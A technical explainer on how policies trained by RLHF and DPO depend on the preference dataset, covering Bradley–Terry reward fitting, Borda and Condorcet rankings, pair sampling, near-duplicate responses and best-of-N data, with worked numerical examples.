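# How policies trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback depend on the preference dataset

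## How human comparisons become a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, which researchers call its policy. RLHF shifts the policy towards the sort of response that people chose. Developers use it mostly for qualities that no automatic check can judge, such as tone, clarity or how much to explain.

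A preference dataset contains only a small sample of what the model could write, compared by a small fraction of the model's eventual readers. The trained policy may therefore reflect the particular comparisons in the dataset as well as what people in general prefer.

### From a prompt to a set of comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave the best-known early description of the whole procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained the InstructGPT models in three stages. First, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning). They then collected comparisons between the model's outputs and used them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single score. Finally, they trained the language model to write responses with high scores. About 40 contractors supplied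 the human judgements, and the comparison data covered some 33,000 prompts.

Given the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?", the fine-tuned model might produce a two-sentence answer, a full paragraph on the breakdown of chlorophyll, and a list of pigments. An annotator reads two of these responses and picks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by showing each contractor between four and nine responses to rank, because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

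The form of the question affects the answer people give. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that some interfaces allow a tie and others force a choice. Some also ask how much better one response is. Yet nearly every developer reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a mild preference looks the same in the data as a strong one.

### Fitting the reward

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has one score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

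$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

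The developer then looks for the scores that maximise the likelihood of the stored choices. With $y^w$ for the chosen response and $y^l$ for the rejected one, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^w) - r(x_i, y_i^l)\big)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. Because $r$ is a neural network, it also scores responses that nobody compared.

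Suppose that people prefer B to A nine times in ten and C to A two times in three. Scores of 0 for A, log 9 (about 2.2) for B and log 2 (about 0.7) for C reproduce both figures exactly. Any scores that match both figures also imply that people prefer B to C nine times in eleven, or 82% of the time. If people prefer B to C only 60% of the time, no scores match all three win rates, and any fit is a compromise. A pair that appears often in the dataset has more terms in the sum, so the fitted scores move closer to matching its win rate.

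### Training the policy against the reward

In the last stage the developer looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

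KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. To compute it, each response that the new policy writes is scored by the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and these scores are averaged. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree and large if the new policy often writes responses that the reference policy almost never wrote. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

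*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first effect matters because annotators compared responses of a certain kind, and the fitted score is a guess for responses far from those.

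The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, simple algebra turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by the exponential of the ratio of the response's reward to the penalty strength, then rescaled to sum to one. The policy that maximises the fitted Bradley–Terry reward, with or without this penalty, is the RLHF solution.

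Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and use the scores from above. With $\beta = 1$, the new probabilities are 14%, 75% and 11%. A stricter penalty, $\beta = 2$, gives 30%, 53% and 17%, while $\beta = 0.5$ puts 95% on B. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the probability of B approaches 100%. A small $\beta$ can therefore make the model almost certain to choose an answer with only a small lead in the fitted scores, and it also amplifies errors in those scores.

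Developers cannot compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model because it sums over every possible response, so they approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model's probabilities based on the score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for $\pi^*$ the other way round, to express the reward through the policy:

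$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The awkward factor $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, and the developer minimises

$$-\sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right)$$

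Direct preference optimization (DPO) is ordinary supervised training on the stored pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. In principle, however, DPO changes little about how a policy depends on its data. It maximises the same likelihood used to fit a reward model and also assumes one score per response, so the policy inherits whatever dependence on the data the fitted reward has.

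In practice, PPO and DPO can produce different policies because PPO samples new responses during training, while DPO trains only on the stored pairs. One consequence, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, though by less, and the freed probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

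### Offline and online data

Offline data are comparisons that the developer collects once, before training. Online data are comparisons collected during training, on responses the current policy has just generated. PPO with a frozen reward model still depends on offline human data, although the reward model scores new responses.

Offline data can come from a model other than the one being trained. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarizing forum posts, using comparisons that another team had collected on the outputs of a different, similarly trained model. Their dialogue experiments used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had released, with response pairs from a model they could not identify.

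Ouyang and colleagues describe a process that can be repeated, in which contractors compare outputs of the latest policy and a new reward model is trained on those comparisons, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), repetition has become the norm in industry, and developers keep revising both the preference data and the reward models.

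Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO-style training now carry labels from a strong AI model instead of people. Developers also disagree about which responses to compare. The team that built Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, found that some of the responses should come from the model being trained. The teams that built Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 in 2025 paired responses from one large model, which were always chosen, with responses from a much smaller one, which were always rejected, on the theory that the contrast between the responses matters more than their origin.

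### Many people, one preference function

Everything so far treats "people" as if they were one person. The preference function makes the averaging explicit. It gives, for any two responses, the probability that a randomly drawn member of a population prefers the first to the second. If a share $\alpha_i$ of the population belongs to type $i$, then

$$p(y\succ y'\mid x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{type } i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y'\}$$

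where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. Averages of this kind can behave in ways that no single member of the population does. Suppose three annotators rank the answers about autumn leaves:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Anna and Carla prefer A to B. Anna and Ben prefer B to C. Ben and Carla prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, yet the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. This is a preference cycle, a paradox Condorcet described in 1785. No set of scores can express it, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If all three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split on each pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*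 (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with the same structure to show that a cycle can arise without irrational annotators. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether individuals hold cyclic preferences, but RLHF faces this problem even if they don't.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, take this as the natural meaning of "best" whenever such a response exists, but the cycle above has none.

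A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the responses it is compared with. The response with the highest Borda score can differ from the Condorcet winner, which is the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. For example, if three of five annotators rank A over B over C and the other two rank B over C over A, then A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. A is the Condorcet winner, with a Borda score of 60%, but B has a higher Borda score of 70% because it wins 40% of comparisons with A and 100% with C.

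Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley–Terry fit used in RLHF ranks responses by Borda score if every pair is equally likely to appear and the data are unlimited. In the example, it puts B first, although three in five annotators place B second. B may well be the better compromise, since the other two annotators place A last. The problem is that this ranking rule comes with the fitting method, and nobody chose it on its merits.

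### Three ways the dataset can shape the policy

The fitted scores depend on the *pair distribution*, which is how often each pair of responses appears in the comparisons. If the developer draws both responses in each pair from the same model, a result of Munos and colleagues implies that the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against that model's own output. With the five annotators above, the top-ranked response then depends on how often the model writes C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the model's responses, A gets the highest score. If it makes up more than a fifth, B does, because the annotators prefer B to C more often than they prefer A to C. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases and the calculation assumes unlimited data, so the difference comes from the pair distribution alone.

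More comparisons of the same kind are therefore not enough to remove this dependence. Even with unlimited comparisons, it disappears only if one set of scores reproduces every win rate exactly, or if the developer stops using a single score for each response. Nash and Stackelberg policies, which come from game theory, are defined directly from the preference function instead of from such scores.

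The *amount of data* matters because of sampling error. Among the five annotators, A beats B 60% of the time. If an annotator is drawn at random for each comparison, B will still come out ahead about one time in six after ten comparisons, and less than one time in fifty after a hundred. Real datasets spread their comparisons over tens of thousands of prompts, each with countless possible responses, so most pairs are never compared and the model has to generalise from those that are. Abandoning scores does not help. Munos and colleagues concede that a model of the preference function, fitted to finite data, may also depend on which comparisons the data contain, since it will be more accurate where comparisons are plentiful.

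The *annotator population* is the set of people whose comparisons the developer collects. If one of the three majority annotators is replaced with someone who ranks B over C over A, the majority preference between A and B reverses. This changes the preference function itself, so more data or a better balance of pairs will not recover the answer a different group would have given. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose paying customers are mostly well off. Most of these customers have no use for information about a grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less, which considerably harms the students who need it.

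Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mainly their contractors and researchers. To test how far the results carried over to other contractors, they trained reward models on data from four fifths of the contractors. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training data. The gap is small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the comparison provides little evidence about a population that differs in age, language or politics.

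### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A mathematical proof can show, under stated assumptions, that a dependence exists or that some alternative to RLHF avoids it. It does not give the size of the effect in an actual model. Statistical theory comes closer, with bounds on how fast a policy's error shrinks as comparisons are added. It also gives conditions on coverage, which is the extent to which the data include the responses and pairs that a method must judge. Worst-case theorems bound how badly a method can serve a mixed population, but the population that reaches the bound may not resemble any real one.

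Training experiments can measure an effect directly because the experimenter can change the data or the objective and keep everything else fixed. Many of these experiments use small models and rely on another AI model for judgments. Pásztor and colleagues, for example, used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and scored most of their comparisons with a learned preference model.

Studies of annotators and released models rarely make it possible to trace a model's behaviour back to the human comparisons used to train it. Few developers publish human preference data along with how they collected it. Lambert calls Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets the best exceptions and says the link between data and behaviour in commercial models is largely unaudited.

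## Proofs that the fitted reward depends on which responses were compared

A few lines of calculus on the Bradley–Terry likelihood prove that the fitted scores depend on the distribution of compared pairs, even with unlimited data. The proof also shows when this dependence disappears.

### What the best fit has to match

Take one prompt with a finite list of responses, and suppose there are so many comparisons that the recorded win rates equal the population's. Write the preference function as $p(y\succ y')$, and let $w_{yy'}$ be the share of all comparisons that pit $y$ against $y'$. The average log-likelihood of the data has one term for each pair:

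$$L(r)=\sum_{\{y,y'\}} w_{yy'}\Big[p(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+p(y'\succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(y')-r(y)\big)\Big]$$

Now raise $r(y)$ slightly and leave the other scores alone. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so the pair $\{y,y'\}$ changes the likelihood at the rate $w_{yy'}\big[p(y\succ y')-\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]$. At the best fit, these rates must cancel out over all the opponents of $y$:

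$$\sum_{y'} w_{yy'}\,p(y\succ y')=\sum_{y'} w_{yy'}\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

The left side is how often $y$ wins in the data, and the right side is how often the fitted scores predict that it wins. These totals must match for every response, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. Ten responses have 45 pairwise win rates but only nine independent gaps between scores, so the fit usually overestimates some win rates and underestimates others. The weights $w_{yy'}$ determine how much each pair's error counts toward the total.

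Munos and colleagues prove this condition for the case where both responses in each pair come independently from the same policy $\pi$. The weight of a pair is then proportional to $\pi(y)\,\pi(y')$, and the condition becomes

$$p(y\succ\pi)=\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

where $p(y\succ\pi)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against responses written by $\pi$. It holds for every response that $\pi$ can write. In practice developers often add a penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite even if one response wins every comparison. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extended the condition to this case. Each response's actual average win rate then equals the predicted one plus a term proportional to its score, so the fit slightly underestimates how often the best responses win.

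### Different sampling, different scores

Suppose the best fit under $\pi$ gets at least one win rate wrong. Munos and colleagues prove that some other policy $\pi'$ can produce exactly the same responses as $\pi$, but its comparisons lead to different scores.

Their $\pi'$ is a mixture. Half the time it writes $y'$, and the other half it does whatever $\pi$ would do. Any win rate against $\pi'$ is therefore an average of two others:

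$$p(y\succ\pi')=\tfrac12\,p(y\succ\pi)+\tfrac12\,p(y\succ y')$$

The old scores' predicted win rates obey the same equation. These scores predict the first half correctly, because they satisfy the matching condition for $\pi$, but by assumption they predict the second half incorrectly. They therefore violate the matching condition for $\pi'$, so a different set of scores must fit the new comparisons best.

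This argument shows only that the gap between $y$ and *some* other response changes, but the theorem is about the gap between $y$ and $y'$. We can prove that this gap changes by choosing a $\pi'$ that produces $y'$ with probability $1-\delta$. All other opponents then have total weight $\delta$, so the matching condition implies that the fitted win rate of $y$ over $y'$ is within $\delta/(1-\delta)$ of the true one. If $\delta$ is small enough, the fitted win rate therefore can't equal its old, wrong value.

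If nearly every comparison involves the same stock answer, a response's score depends almost entirely on how well the response does against that answer.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the change. If one set of scores comes close to reproducing all the win rates, the fitted scores may barely change when the sampling changes. Worked examples are needed to show whether the change can be large enough to matter, particularly by changing which response scores highest.

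### The Borda ranking and its sampling condition

The matching condition leads directly to the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score. Define

$$g(t)=\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,\sigma\big(t-r(y')\big)$$

Under the condition, $g(r(y))=p(y\succ\pi)$ for every response $y$. Since $g$ is increasing and is the same for every response, a response with a higher average win rate always has a higher score.

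This step requires every response to be compared with the same mix of other responses. Sampling all pairs equally ensures this, as does drawing both responses from one policy. If some responses are compared mostly with weak ones, the fit adjusts for this, much as a chess rating does, and the ranking may differ from the one given by raw win rates. The step also requires that the reward function can take any value on any response, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) spells out.

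*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for an arbitrary sampling distribution and shows by example that a small change in that distribution can change which response scores highest. In the example, there are two equally large groups of users. One group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own group's rewards. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, the second response gets the highest score. At 4%, the first response does.

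The flip is easy here because the population is almost evenly split between the first two responses, with 49.8% preferring the first. The first response beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time. Once the third response makes up about 3.7% of the sample, this advantage outweighs the first response's small deficit against the second. Because the example relies on a near-tie, it is weak evidence about cases where one response is clearly ahead.

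Shirali and colleagues also tested a real disagreement, using a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each answer. When all answers were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers gave a different answer the highest score. However, the respondents never compared pairs of answers, and the researchers selected this question from a larger set of surveys. The example shows that ordinary political disagreement can be enough to cause a reversal, but it doesn't establish how common reversals are.

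### Example 1: a preference cycle

Let 40% of a population rank three responses A over B over C, 35% rank them B over C over A, and 25% rank them C over A over B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

If the dataset contains only two of the three pairs, the fit can reproduce both win rates exactly. Without comparisons of A and C, the reward gap between A and B is $\log(0.65/0.35)\approx 0.62$ and the gap between B and C is $\log(0.75/0.25)\approx 1.10$. The fit therefore gives A the highest reward and implies that 85% of people prefer A to C, when only 40% do.

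| Pairs in the data | Fitted ranking | Predicted rate for the missing pair | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB and BC | A, B, C | 85% prefer A to C | 40% |
| BC and AC | B, C, A | 82% prefer B to A | 35% |
| AC and AB | C, A, B | 74% prefer C to B | 25% |
| All three, equally often | B, A, C | none missing | n/a |

Any of the three responses can get the highest fitted reward, depending on which pair is left out. How often each remaining pair appears makes no difference, because the fit matches the preferences in both.

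If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda score, or average win rate, which is 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. The fitted scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C. They imply that 52% of people prefer B to A, although 65% actually prefer A.

Training magnifies this small lead. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF solution produces B 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%. With no penalty, it produces only B. A Nash policy for the same population would mix all three responses regardless of how the pairs were sampled.

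Pásztor and colleagues use the same three rankings to show that a missing pair can determine which response wins. They write that all annotators prefer A to B and B to C, but under the group shares in their example, only majorities do. This matters for the fit because if everyone preferred A to B, the likelihood would keep rising as the reward gap between them grew, so no finite gap would be best.

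### Example 2: a Condorcet winner that loses

The winner can change even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 50% of a population rank A over B over C, 10% rank B over A over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 5% rank C over A over B. Then 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the majority preferences rank A first, B second, and C third.

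With equal sampling, B still gets the highest score. It wins 70% of its comparisons on average, compared with 57.5% for A, because it beats C far more often than A does. The fitted scores predict that 59% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

More comparisons of A with B push the fit towards the true rate for that pair. Suppose AB appears $k$ times as often as each of the other two pairs. At the switching point A and B have equal scores, both higher than C's by some gap $s$, and the matching conditions for A and B are

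$$k(0.55-0.5)+\big(0.60-\sigma(s)\big)=0,\qquad k(0.45-0.5)+\big(0.95-\sigma(s)\big)=0$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $0.35-0.10\,k=0$, so $k=3.5$. A tie is possible at no other value of $k$. B leads when $k=1$, and A leads when $k$ is very large, because the fit then comes close to the true AB rate. So A wins only if AB appears more than 3.5 times as often as each other pair, or in about 64% of all comparisons. The same steps work for any population in which A beats B head to head but B does better against C:

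$$k=\frac{p(B\succ C)-p(A\succ C)}{p(A\succ B)-p(B\succ A)}$$

The threshold is high if B has a large advantage against the third response and A's lead over B is narrow.

If a single model writes both responses in each pair, the response with the highest reward again depends on how often the model writes C. A scores highest if C makes up less than an eighth of the model's output, and above that B does. The top response can therefore change when developers keep collecting data during training. A first round of comparisons on a model that writes all three responses equally often gives B the highest score, and training on those scores makes C rarer. If C falls below an eighth, the next reward model scores A highest, even though people's preferences haven't changed. Munos and colleagues make the general point that a reward model from one round is no longer correct for the next and has to be learned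 again.

As in the earlier five-annotator example, B may be the better compromise, since only 5% of people rank it last and 35% rank A last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats a similar result as counterintuitive, because the response that most people put first does not win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring consensus candidates, and suggests this may be one reason language models can feel like a "safe average". The rule also meets a basic requirement in voting theory, which is that a response never ranks above one that everybody prefers to it. But neither favouring the compromise nor favouring the majority's first choice gives a reason for the winner to change when AB comparisons go from three times as common as the other pairs to four times.

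### Near-duplicate responses

A model sampled many times on the same prompt often writes nearly identical responses. Each near-duplicate adds comparisons, which changes the mix of responses that every other response is compared with.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a copy of one response can change which response ranks first. In their example, the population has three groups, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Across the whole population, 64% prefer A to B, 64% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. With each pair sampled equally, A has the highest average win rate. If an exact copy of C is added, B ranks first instead, because A and B each face C twice and B beats C more often than A does.

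Adding copies of a response can even lower its rank. In Example 2, B ranks first under equal sampling. If the dataset contains seven versions of B, one A and one C, and all pairs are equally common, A ranks first. The extra copies add comparisons between A and B, which A wins 55% of the time, and make C, which B beats easily, a smaller part of the data.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to merge because there is no natural cut-off for how similar two texts must be. Procaccia and colleagues instead propose reweighting the responses. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the likelihood term for each pair by the weights of both responses.

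Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three points at corners of a square, which get 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a fourth point very close to the third changes the weights to about 34%, 24%, 2.5% and 39.5%. The two neighboring points together get about 42%, compared with 37.5% for the third point alone, so the other two lose only a little. They prove that with this method, adding a response changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if it is close enough to an existing one. The proof assumes that people's rewards change smoothly with distance and that the data give the true win rate for every pair.

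The weighted scores still rank responses by average win rate, but the average is over the whole space of possible responses instead of those a model happened to write. This makes the scores less sensitive to accidental repetition. However, the developer has to choose the space and decide what counts as close, and these choices also affect the scores.

To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model trained on the original dataset gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. When trained on the dataset with near-copies added, it gave its highest average score to descriptions about art. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with both datasets. The experiment used one prompt, simulated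 annotators and a deliberately uneven set of descriptions, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

### Data built by choosing the best of several responses

Many developers build comparisons by sampling $N$ responses to a prompt, marking the best as chosen, and taking the rejected response from the rest. Some pick the rejected response at random and others pick the worst. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what reward a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data. They assume that a single hidden reward determines which response is better, so annotators never disagree.

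The calculation is cleanest if the rejected response is a fresh sample from the model instead of one of the original $N$. The fitted reward is then

$$r(y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ and $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is the probability that $y$ comes out as the best of $N$. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's output that is no better than $y$. For $y$ to be the best of $N$, one sample must be $y$ and the other $N-1$ must be no better. If each individual response is rare, this gives

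$$r(y)\approx (N-1)\log F(y)+\text{constant}$$

The fit therefore always puts the responses in the right order, but the gaps between scores depend on $N$ and on what else the model tends to write. For example, suppose one response is better than 90% of the model's output and another is better than half of it. With $N=2$, their scores differ by 0.59, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 64% for the better response. With $N=8$, the gap is seven times as large and the predicted win rate is 98%. The hidden reward is the same in both cases, and the formula depends only on the order it implies, not on its size.

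The size of the gaps matters because RLHF turns them into probabilities. If the reference policy is the model that wrote the samples and $\beta=1$, the RLHF solution is exactly $P_{\text{best}}$, the distribution of the best of $N$ samples. A smaller $\beta$ has much the same effect as a larger $N$. For example, with $N=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, the trained policy's responses are distributed roughly like the best of three samples. A developer who changes $N$ without adjusting $\beta$ in effect changes the strength of the penalty.

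In the methods that developers use, unlike in the simpler version, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same batch. The better response in a pair always wins, so an unrestricted fit would push every reward gap towards infinity. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward function is bounded, the fitted gaps approach those of the simpler version as $N$ grows. The average squared difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is chosen at random, and exponentially when it is the worst one. Their guarantee that the fitted reward orders responses correctly assumes a single hidden reward, so it doesn't apply to populations whose members disagree, such as those in Examples 1 and 2.

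### DPO with a limited policy

So far the scores could take any value. In DPO, however, the policy defines the reward, and a policy with a limited number of parameters can't represent every reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this makes DPO depend on the pair distribution even if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

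They prove that DPO picks, from the rewards its policy can represent, the one that minimises

$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} n_{yy'}\,d\big(p(y\succ y')\,\|\,\hat p(y\succ y')\big)$$

where $n_{yy'}$ is the number of comparisons of each pair, $\hat p$ is the win rate implied by the policy, and $d$ is the KL divergence between the two win rates. If the policy can represent the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the counts determine which errors DPO tolerates.

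The example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each response is equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes X more likely and Y less likely, so the policy can't give X a higher probability than Z without giving Y a lower probability than Z.

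Comparisons of X with Z favour X and push $\theta$ up. Comparisons that involve Y push it down, which is the right direction because Y is the best response. Setting the derivative of the DPO objective to zero at $\theta=0$ shows that $\theta$ goes up if XZ appears more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs. If nearly all comparisons are of X and Z, and $\beta=1$, the probability of Y falls from 33% to 9%. The average true reward drops from 2 to about 1.85, so the trained policy is worse than the starting one. This happens even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a starting policy that writes every response often.

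Two-stage RLHF avoids the problem here because a separate reward model can learn the true scores of 2, 3 and 1 from any of these datasets, and reinforcement learning then moves $\theta$ in the right direction. If the reward model couldn't represent the true scores either, its fit would be the same kind of compromise and would also depend on the pair counts.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO that adds an adjustable number for each response in the data. These numbers can change the reward only in ways that would leave the RLHF solution the same, at least for policies close to the reference. In one test, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a general preference dataset and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. The tests didn't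 vary how often each pair appeared, so they support the new method but don't show how much the pair counts affect DPO in a model of that size. A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, though real language models also have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

### When the dependence disappears

Suppose that some true scores $r^*$ reproduce the population's win rate for every pair. Each pair's likelihood term is highest only when the predicted win rate equals the true one. The true scores achieve this for all pairs at once, so they maximise the likelihood however the pairs are weighted. Any other scores that do equally well must predict the same win rate as $r^*$ for every pair in the data.

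If a chain of compared pairs connects two responses that nobody compared directly, adding the gaps along the chain gives the correct gap between them. For example, the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. But if the data contain only comparisons of A with B and of C with D, the developer could add ten points to both C and D without changing the likelihood. So the pair distribution has no effect on the fit if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the compared pairs connect all the responses to a prompt, and the reward model can represent the true scores. Different prompts don't need to be connected, since RLHF only uses differences between responses to the same prompt.

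The first of these conditions is the hardest to meet. It can fail even if every individual satisfies it, because, as Shirali and colleagues prove, a mixture of people with different Bradley–Terry scores doesn't generally follow the Bradley–Terry model. The failure can be severe, as in the duplicate example above, where three groups each fit the model perfectly but together produce a cycle.

If both responses in each pair come from the same policy, a weaker condition is enough to keep the ranking of A and B from depending on which responses were compared, though the gap between their scores can still change. The condition is that A wins at least as often as B against every possible opponent, including A and B themselves. A's average win rate is then at least as high as B's for any mix of opponents, and so A's score is at least as high as B's. Example 2 violates this condition because B does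 much better than A against C. The condition seems likely to hold on questions where one answer is better for nearly everyone, such as a correct answer against a wrong one.

Even a perfectly fitted reward doesn't guarantee the policy that people prefer. Munos and colleagues show this with the scores used earlier to illustrate the fit, 0 for A, log 9 for B and log 2 for C. Without constraints, the policy with the highest average reward always writes B. But suppose the policy must write A twice as often as B, as a strong penalty might roughly require. Writing A two thirds of the time and B one third then earns the highest average reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always writing C. Yet people prefer C to that mixture, by 50 to 49. The margin is tiny, but the mismatch isn't caused by how the pairs were sampled.

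### When RLHF respects majorities

Examples 1 and 2 assume that many people judge each pair. Real datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, which can change the result. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2025) proves that if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF ranks responses in line with pairwise majorities and puts a Condorcet winner first.

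Having a single label per pair helps because the data then contain no conflicting labels for the same pair. If the labels also don't form a cycle, some set of scores ranks every chosen response above the rejected one, and multiplying those scores by a large enough number brings the likelihood as close to 1 as desired. Misordering even one pair would keep the likelihood well below 1. The best fit therefore agrees with every label, regardless of how often each pair appears in the data.

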